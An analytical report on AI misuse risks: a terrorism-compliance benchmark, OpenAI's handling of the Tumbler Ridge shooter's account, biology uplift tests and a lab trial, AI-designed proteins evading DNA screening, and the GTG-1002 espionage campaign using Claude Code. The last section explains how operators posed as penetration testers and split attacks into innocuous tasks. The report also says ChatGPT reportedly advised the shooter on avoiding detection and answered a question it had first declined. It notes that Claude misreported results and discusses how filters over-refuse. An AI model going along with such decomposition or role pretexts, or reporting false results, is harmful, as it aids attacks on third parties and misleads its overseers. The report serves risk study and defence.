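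The sample also included two models whose safeguards third parties had deliberately removed. These complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would raise the outright refusal rate only slightly, from 57% to about 61%, assuming that every model received the same number of questions and that the two altered models refused whatever they did not answer.

Grading is a bigger source of doubt. Tech Against Terrorism's most alarming claim is that about a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Deciding what counts as real help takes judgement, and graders can be badly wrong, as the AI grader in the FUSE tests was. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in a worrying result, because it paid for the pilot and recommends that developers adopt public tests built by terrorism specialists such as its own staff. The estimate may still be right,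 but other graders should check it before anyone bases policy on it.

The benchmark also did not measure needless refusals, and some of the answers counted in the 42% compliance rate under the research wording would have been appropriate for a real researcher. Tech Against Terrorism describes all its figures as lower bounds, because a real user can rephrase a question or keep pressing. This is fair for the compliance rates but less convincing for the estimate of real help, which generous grading could inflate.

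### Efficiency or new powers

Sceptics argue that AI gives terrorists little beyond efficiency, and the CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian makes this case well. Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about technology, because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group. Much of the information that a chatbot provides is already online, and the chatbot mainly organises it faster and tailors it to the user. Many attacks fail because the attackers panic, lack experience or get the logistics wrong, and AI cannot eliminate those problems. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent and call AI's effect on planning "evolutionary rather than transformational".

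Tech Against Terrorism tested the claim that the information is public. Its testers ran automated web searches equivalent to each request, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how much the model added. The finding that a third of responses gave extra help comes from this comparison. If the grading is sound, the finding is good evidence that a chatbot can do more than repeat the first page of search results.

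However, the comparison is between two texts, not two people. A would-be attacker with better instructions may still panic or get the logistics wrong. The choice of baseline also matters, because a person who is bad at searching would gain more from a chatbot than the benchmark suggests, and a patient expert would gain less.

Brobst disagrees with the CSIS paper about how far information can make up for incompetence. He argues that easier access to information can fix technical mistakes and poor logistics. He contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five dead, with the far deadlier Oklahoma City bombing, whose perpetrators had access to better information. But he attributes the Oklahoma City bombers' knowledge partly to military training, which a chatbot can't provide, and this weakens the example.

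Greater efficiency can still lead to deaths if a lack of time or confidence is holding an attacker back. Brobst reports that police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with more than 70 deaths in total. These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not how many of the attacks would have happened without them. A human uplift trial could in principle measure how much difference chatbots make, but it is hard to imagine an ethics board approving a randomised trial of attack planning.

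### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The newspaper The Republic reported that OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk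 of serious physical harm to others.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, citing anonymous sources. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to the summary in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The monitoring therefore worked, at least until employees had to decide what to do. A pre-release test could not have revealed the weakness, because it was in the company's rule for calling the police and not in the model.

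The imminence requirement fit this case poorly. Someone thinking about an attack eight months ahead poses no imminent risk, however serious the intention. The requirement makes more sense for deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight than for deciding whether the police should know about a person at all.

Banning the account did not stop her from using ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return. When OpenAI closed the first account, it lost track of a user it had reason to worry about, and it had not told anyone else about her.

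The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports that a provincial official met OpenAI on 11 February, the day after the shooting, to discuss a possible Canadian office. OpenAI asked for a police contact on 12 February. The provincial government has complained about how OpenAI made contact, saying the company never told anyone in government that it might hold evidence.

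What ChatGPT told her is less certain. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on parts of her chat history and on unnamed sources, reports that ChatGPT advised her on building and using firearms and told her how to avoid being flagged again. In one exchange, it reportedly declined a question and then answered when she tried again. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that an earlier article in the magazine's series did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions for the later one. If the account is accurate, the safeguards failed in addition to the referral rule. The public may soon be able to check the account, because OpenAI has lost a court bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge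 shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

She may also have had human help. In October the FBI arrested a person in Washington State and accused them of giving her advice and money over the six months before the shooting. The accused has pleaded not guilty. The court documents do not mention ChatGPT, so even with a full set of chat logs, it may not be possible to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

Nobody knows whether a warning from OpenAI to police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A warning might have led them to look harder at what weapons were in the house, or they might have filed it without acting on it. In July the RCMP's criminal investigation was still open and a coroner's inquest was still to come, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action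 against OpenAI*.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company designed an unsafe product, was negligent in not alerting the police, and could have prevented the shooting by following its own reviewers' advice. The victims' families have sued separately. Sam Altman apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

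### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral and would have referred the account under the new ones. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider calling the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

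She dated the work with experts on the criteria to several months before the letter, so some of the changes may predate the attack. If so, OpenAI did not use them to reopen this case in time. The company's post of 28 April describes the criteria as flexible but still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before the company notifies the police. It is hard to tell how a user eight months away from an attack would meet that condition. OpenAI may well be right that it would now refer the account, but a reader of the published rule could not have predicted that.

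### A duty to tell the police

After the shooting, British Columbia asked for a law requiring AI companies to report violent content to the police. The main practical objection is that very few users who write about violence plan to commit it, so even an accurate system would mostly report innocent people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a deadly attack. Software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged planners to the police, along with 1% of the other people flagged.

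| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | about 500 million |
| Flagged by software | 45 | about 500,000 |
| Referred to police | about 40 | about 5,000 |

The software correctly leaves 99.9% of innocent users unflagged, yet only about one flag in 11,000 identifies someone planning an attack. If reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people flagged, the police still get about 125 names for every real planner. For half the referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to clear about 99.992% of the innocent people flagged, which no one reading chat logs is likely to manage.

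Whether 125 names per planner is too many depends on what the police do with them. Checking a name against gun licences and earlier call-outs takes little work. Sending officers to 5,000 homes would frighten many people who had done nothing, including teenagers writing horror stories. OpenAI made a similar argument to the Globe and Mail, saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

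The arithmetic is a strong argument against reporting every flag, but a much weaker defence of OpenAI's decision in this case, because its staff had already reviewed the account and judged it bad enough to ban. People banned for violent content are a far smaller group than all users, and presumably a more dangerous one. But the account is widely known because of how the case ended, and hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. A fair judgment would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned whose owners never hurt anyone.

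In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, also objects on privacy grounds. He argues that companies can find dangerous conversations only by scanning a vast number of lawful ones, and he expects people to avoid sensitive subjects as a result, including their own mental health. He also worries that the police would receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The scanning objection is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, since OpenAI already scans conversations for violations. The concern about judges is harder to answer, because a duty to report would turn a company's private suspicion into a police matter before any court had looked at it.

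The bill Neilson is writing about, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), contains no such duty. The federal government introduced it as Bill C-34 on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Companies would also have to publish safety plans with figures on what users flag and how much content the companies moderate. Neilson reports that the plans would have to give the company's criteria for alerting the RCMP, if it has any. He fears that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report people whenever they were in doubt.

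British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but regretted that it did not require reports to the police. The federal minister told her that the government wanted guidelines on reporting instead, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Publishing the criteria seems a reasonable first step. It would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many accounts they ban for violent content, how many they refer, and how many referrals the police find serious. With those figures, a legislature could set a narrow duty to refer the worst cases after expert review, without having to guess how many referrals would be false alarms.

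None of this is law yet. The government's own review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights it affects. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026). Sharma's party had by then lost power in British Columbia. In CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), she asked the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa for Criminal Code changes. Each company decides for itself when to call the police until the bill's provisions come into force, which DLA Piper expects may take years even if Parliament passes the bill quickly.

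## Biology test scores and a laboratory trial with novices

Nearly every published safety framework tracks biological weapons, so developers did test for the right harm here. It is less certain that the test scores reflect real danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, beginners with access to models of the same generation were no more likely to complete a set of virus-production tasks in a real laboratory than beginners with only the internet.

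### What the written tests measure

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known written test in this field. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. Troubleshooting is worth testing because textbooks teach it badly, and a person who can't do it will probably get stuck the first time an experiment fails.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%. Biology novices with help from AI models scored 28%. The latest models, working without a human, scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

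The novices did better than the experts but only about half as well as the latest models did alone. The novices had older models, which may explain part of the gap. But a person can also make the result worse by asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer. A model's own score therefore overstates how well a beginner would do with its help.

AI models still help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

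A written test can also understate danger, because an attacker can ask again with a photograph of the failed experiment. Test questions may be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI made this criticism of existing tests in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which introduced a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

When models scored below experts on these tests, the low scores helped developers argue that a model was safe. Models now beat the experts on most of the tests, so the scores no longer support that argument. But high scores don't establish that a beginner with a chatbot could make a virus.

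### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports its randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

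The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models before assignment. The developers' safety classifiers were off, as in a capability evaluation.

The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

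The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

Other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, so that result could be due to chance. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, finishing the DNA task.

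Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model, in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%.

### What a trial of this size could detect

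With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose AI had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 76 people in each group, the researchers would have expected about 5 successes without AI and 10 with it, a gap of 5 people. But both numbers vary by chance, and the standard deviation of the gap is

√(76 × 0.066 × 0.934 + 76 × 0.132 × 0.868) ≈ 3.7 people.

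In the usual two-sided test, a gap is significant only if it exceeds about 1.96 standard deviations, which is roughly 7 people here. A gap that averages 5 people, with a standard deviation of 3.7, will be that large about 28% of the time. The trial would therefore have missed a true doubling nearly three times in four.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and so requires a smaller gap, about 6 people. By the same rough method, this raises the chance of detecting a doubling to about 39%. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. With the one-sided test, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

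The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be much harder than almost anyone had expected, with or without AI.

### What the null result means

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. Forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would finish, which would be about 21 of the 77. Only 4 did, and a result that low would be practically impossible if the forecast were right. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than tripled a novice's chance of completing a typical task. The written scores therefore don't prove that a chatbot could turn a student into a virologist. According to METR's article, written by a co-author of the trial, several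 people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

But the trial could not distinguish no help from a doubling, and most of the secondary results lean towards some help. It would therefore be wrong to report that AI gives novices no help.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to acquire without being noticed. They also worked on separate tasks that they never had to combine. Even the few who finished were therefore a long way from making a weapon. However, an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be more motivated than the participants, who were students paid by the hour.

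A Forecasting Research Institute survey suggests that laboratory skill and real attacks are only loosely linked. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is still a large increase, given how many people an outbreak could kill.

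People disagree most about why the AI group did no better. Many biologists point to tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire only by doing it. If they are right, a better chatbot will not remove the obstacle. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text.

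The cell task gives some evidence against this explanation. It depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the novices without AI completed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience offers little protection because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

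Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, looked for another explanation in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock before assembling them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces. Many of them had asked for several pieces, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Counting what people used in their last attempt gives a different picture:

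| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By the original count, 56 people had the right pieces and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill. By the new count, 29 people had the right pieces, which raises the success rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at the selection stage, which should have suited the models because it is done entirely on a computer.

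The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because the 29 who chose correctly were presumably more careful or more able than the rest and might have done better at the bench anyway. SecureBio has also taken a side in this argument, since its scientists wrote the article against the tacit-knowledge barrier. Still, the notebooks are better evidence of what people did than their requests for materials, and the recount indicates that bad advice is a serious part of the explanation.

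This matters for newer models because developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered the participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. Their expectation is plausible, but the evidence for it also comes from text. No finished trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for an open-weight model, bases its biology evaluation on text questions and a small planning exercise without a laboratory.

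Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. This trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. According to METR's article, it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. METR attributes the shortage of trials more to a lack of skilled staff than to a lack of money. It proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the written test scores correctly. Between trials, companies would keep releasing models based on the written tests, and they would tighten safeguards if a trial had worrying results. METR acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

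### Adding safeguards when tests cannot rule out danger

The leading developers added safeguards without waiting for the trial. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with biological weapons. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, "High" for biology and chemistry. This rating means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but added the safeguards anyway.

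This interim rule reverses the burden of proof, so a developer adds filters and monitoring unless it can show that the model falls short of the threshold. This is reasonable when tests are better at detecting danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

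The rule becomes harder to follow at higher levels of danger. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that getting a clear answer might soon be impossible. The model was still publicly available, although in 2025 the same kind of doubt at the lower threshold had been enough to change how Anthropic released a model.

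Anthropic's current policy has a lower threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In 2026 Anthropic has treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 and kept the CB-1 safeguards on them, but has judged, on mixed evidence, that they fall short of CB-2. Developers thus apply the "cannot rule out" standard when the remedy is a filter, but rely on an overall judgment when the remedy might be to withhold the model.

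A practical reason to treat the two thresholds differently is that no developer could prove that a capable model would never help a state laboratory, so strictly requiring that proof would amount to a ban on capable models. But a developer that treats them differently should say what evidence would change its mind. Anthropic has not done this for CB-2, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained.

Filters hinder legitimate biologists, because a classifier that has only the text of a question about growing a virus can't tell whether it came from a vaccine researcher. In the trial, beginners with unfiltered models learned to grow cells, a routine task in medical research, about six days faster, which hints at what blocked users might lose. Filters aimed narrowly at dangerous work would preserve most of that help, but broad ones would not.

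There is little evidence about how much safeguards hinder legitimate biology research. METR's article argues that introducing them early reduces the problem, because developers can use customer complaints to make models wrongly refuse fewer scientific questions. This is a good reason to start early, but it depends on developers acting on the complaints. Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing how often their models refuse working biologists. They can also exempt known researchers through trusted access.

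The rule seems justified for models that a company runs itself. A needless refusal may lose a researcher an afternoon, and the company can loosen the filter when better evidence arrives, but nobody can undo an epidemic. The rule's main weakness is that it sets no condition for relaxing safeguards. If no test can show that a capable model is safe, "cannot rule out" will apply to every strong model, however small the real danger is. In its article, METR asks developers to think ahead about which results should trigger safeguards. Developers could also decide in advance which trial results would let them relax some.

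### Tools that design proteins and genomes

All of these tests and thresholds are for general models, which answer questions in ordinary language. Biologists also use biological design tools, which are AI models that are trained on proteins or DNA and propose new sequences. A virology quiz doesn't measure what these tools can do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly lightweight model trained on good biological data can design toxins or viruses that infect bacteria, so a rule that covers only the biggest AI models would miss it.

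Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes that these were new viruses in any strong sense. The researchers had further trained the model on a well-known virus and thousands of its relatives, and eukaryote compares the result to a model that has learned one famous poem and recites a variation. The criticism is fair about novelty but less reassuring about safety, because a working variation on a dangerous virus would still be dangerous.

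A protein designed on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* identifies three places to intervene: the design software, the protein sequence it produces, and the DNA that a laboratory has to order to make the protein. Safeguards are most developed for DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA to order use screening software that compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for human review.

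In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could get around this software by rewriting a dangerous protein so that its sequence looked unfamiliar but its predicted shape stayed much the same. The team worked only on computers, so it did not establish that the rewritten proteins would still be harmful. Testing a chatbot could not have revealed this weakness, because it was in a safeguard outside the AI industry.

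The researchers handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. Before publishing, they confidentially told the makers of the screening tools, who produced a fix. The paper then described the problem in general terms, and the sensitive data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva, where other scientists can apply for access. This gave defenders time to respond before the problem became public. The approach suited this case because only a few organisations made the vulnerable software, and they could fix it.

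The repair seems to have held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four repaired tools on short fragments of 5,505 AI-rewritten sequences, because an attacker might order a gene in pieces. They also used 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Two tools worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that it is hard to use current design tools to make a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape the repaired software.

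Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening tools, so an independent test would be welcome. They do report that at 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Wittmann and colleagues also expect comparison with known sequences to become less effective as design tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does, whatever it resembles, beginning with toxins as the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use.

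### The rules on screening DNA orders

Governments have been slower than the software makers. Under a US framework issued in 2024, screening should recognise dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, with a recommended threshold of 50 from October 2026. The framework requires federally funded laboratories to buy from companies that screen, so it doesn't cover private buyers who use companies that don't. In May 2025 the president signed an order that restricted funding for gain-of-function research on pathogens and required officials to revise or replace the framework. Wittmann and colleagues were still using the 2024 version as their standard in July 2026.

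The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to Gemini and to specialised science models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the Act before it can become law.

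One reason for the delay is that screening costs money, and a country that requires it may put its own companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that keeps customers' orders private, and argues that it could make hesitant governments more willing to regulate. The software would remove much of the expense, but companies would still have to pay people to investigate the orders it flags.

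## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. The group split the attack into small technical tasks for Claude, each of which looked legitimate on its own, much as a buyer could order a dangerous gene in pieces.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

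The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. The group's operators built a framework that split each attack into small jobs and handed them to copies of Claude. After a person chose the target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. To get past Claude's training, the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The story was plausible because many companies pay for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a company's systems and report the weaknesses.

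According to Anthropic's public summary, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, such as approving the move from surveying to breaking in and choosing which data to take. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified about the case to Congress that December. He seems to have said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, but the passage is garbled in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In the ten days after the detection, Anthropic investigated, banned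 accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Why no single request gave the campaign away

When a model decides whether to refuse a request, it judges only that request or, at most, the conversation around it. A network administrator might well ask which services are running on a network or whether a password still works. GTG-1002's requests were espionage because the owners of the systems had not agreed to them, and the model could not tell this from the wording.

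Even the full sequence of requests could have passed for a penetration test. The volume of activity, its persistence and the odd collection of targets were probably better clues. A monitor can detect these only by analyzing many requests together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 honest security testers for every attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as a tester to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that the user is an attacker from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is far too low to justify a ban. Ten such requests, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes an attacker about as likely as an honest tester. But if the attacker spreads the ten requests evenly over five accounts, the odds for each account are only 4 in 1,000. Real requests are not independent, since an honest tester who scans one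 network will probably scan another, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but a company that cannot link the accounts would still miss most of it.

An attacker can also divide the work between models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combinations of the models available at the time could produce harmful results much more often than any of those models alone. So even if each model passes its own safety evaluation, the combination may not be safe.

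### What the cyber tests had measured

Anthropic's report does not name the version of Claude that the group used. *baybar's Shortform*, a forum post, infers that it was a model older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, presumably Claude Opus 4.1 or possibly Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic detected the campaign before it released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September.

The tests of Sonnet 4.5 are still informative, because it did as well as Opus 4.1 or better on almost every cyber evaluation. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing report published with the model, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations". baybar quotes a stronger statement from the same report, which was based on red-teamers' feedback, that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". If that was true of Sonnet 4.5, an older and generally weaker model should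 not have been able to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. baybar concludes that Anthropic had underestimated a dangerous ability.

Many of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of one public set of 37 challenges with 30 tries at each. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes a harder private set that also involves finding a flag. Challenges like these measure how hard a problem the model can solve with standard tools and no human help.

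GTG-1002 relied mostly on common open-source tools, so Claude rarely had to solve an especially hard problem. It had to do routine work quickly against many targets. Skilled people had built the software it worked in for the purpose, and someone checked the results. One reply to baybar's post argued that a model's inability to carry out advanced attacks offers little protection when simple ones are enough.

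Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. The system card warned that better supporting software, looser limits and repeated attempts might bring out "untapped potential" that the evaluations missed. It also listed three threat models: more high-consequence attacks by less skilled groups, many more small attacks, and help for the most sophisticated groups, including states. It noted that a model might make a difference in the last case even if it did only a small part of an attack. GTG-1002 fits that description well. But Anthropic's scaling policy at the time had no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so no cybersecurity test score would have automatically required stronger safeguards.

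On the public evidence, the campaign doesn't contradict the judgement about catastrophic operations, since the group stole data from a few organisations and caused no known disaster. The statement about mostly autonomous operations is harder to defend. In another reply to baybar, someone suggested that Anthropic may not have counted the campaign as mostly autonomous, which is possible given how many decisions people made. Yet about six weeks after releasing the system card, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Most likely, the tests were sound but measured something narrower than the system card's wording implied.

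### Doubts about the disclosure

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to check its account. Its report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for on their networks. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing defences could detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Murray (2025), in *An AI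 lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also reported that many in the industry were underwhelmed.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to release them to the public. This is a fair answer for those partners, who could search their own networks. It doesn't help small companies without an agreement, which could not do the same, or independent researchers, who still had no way to test Anthropic's claims.

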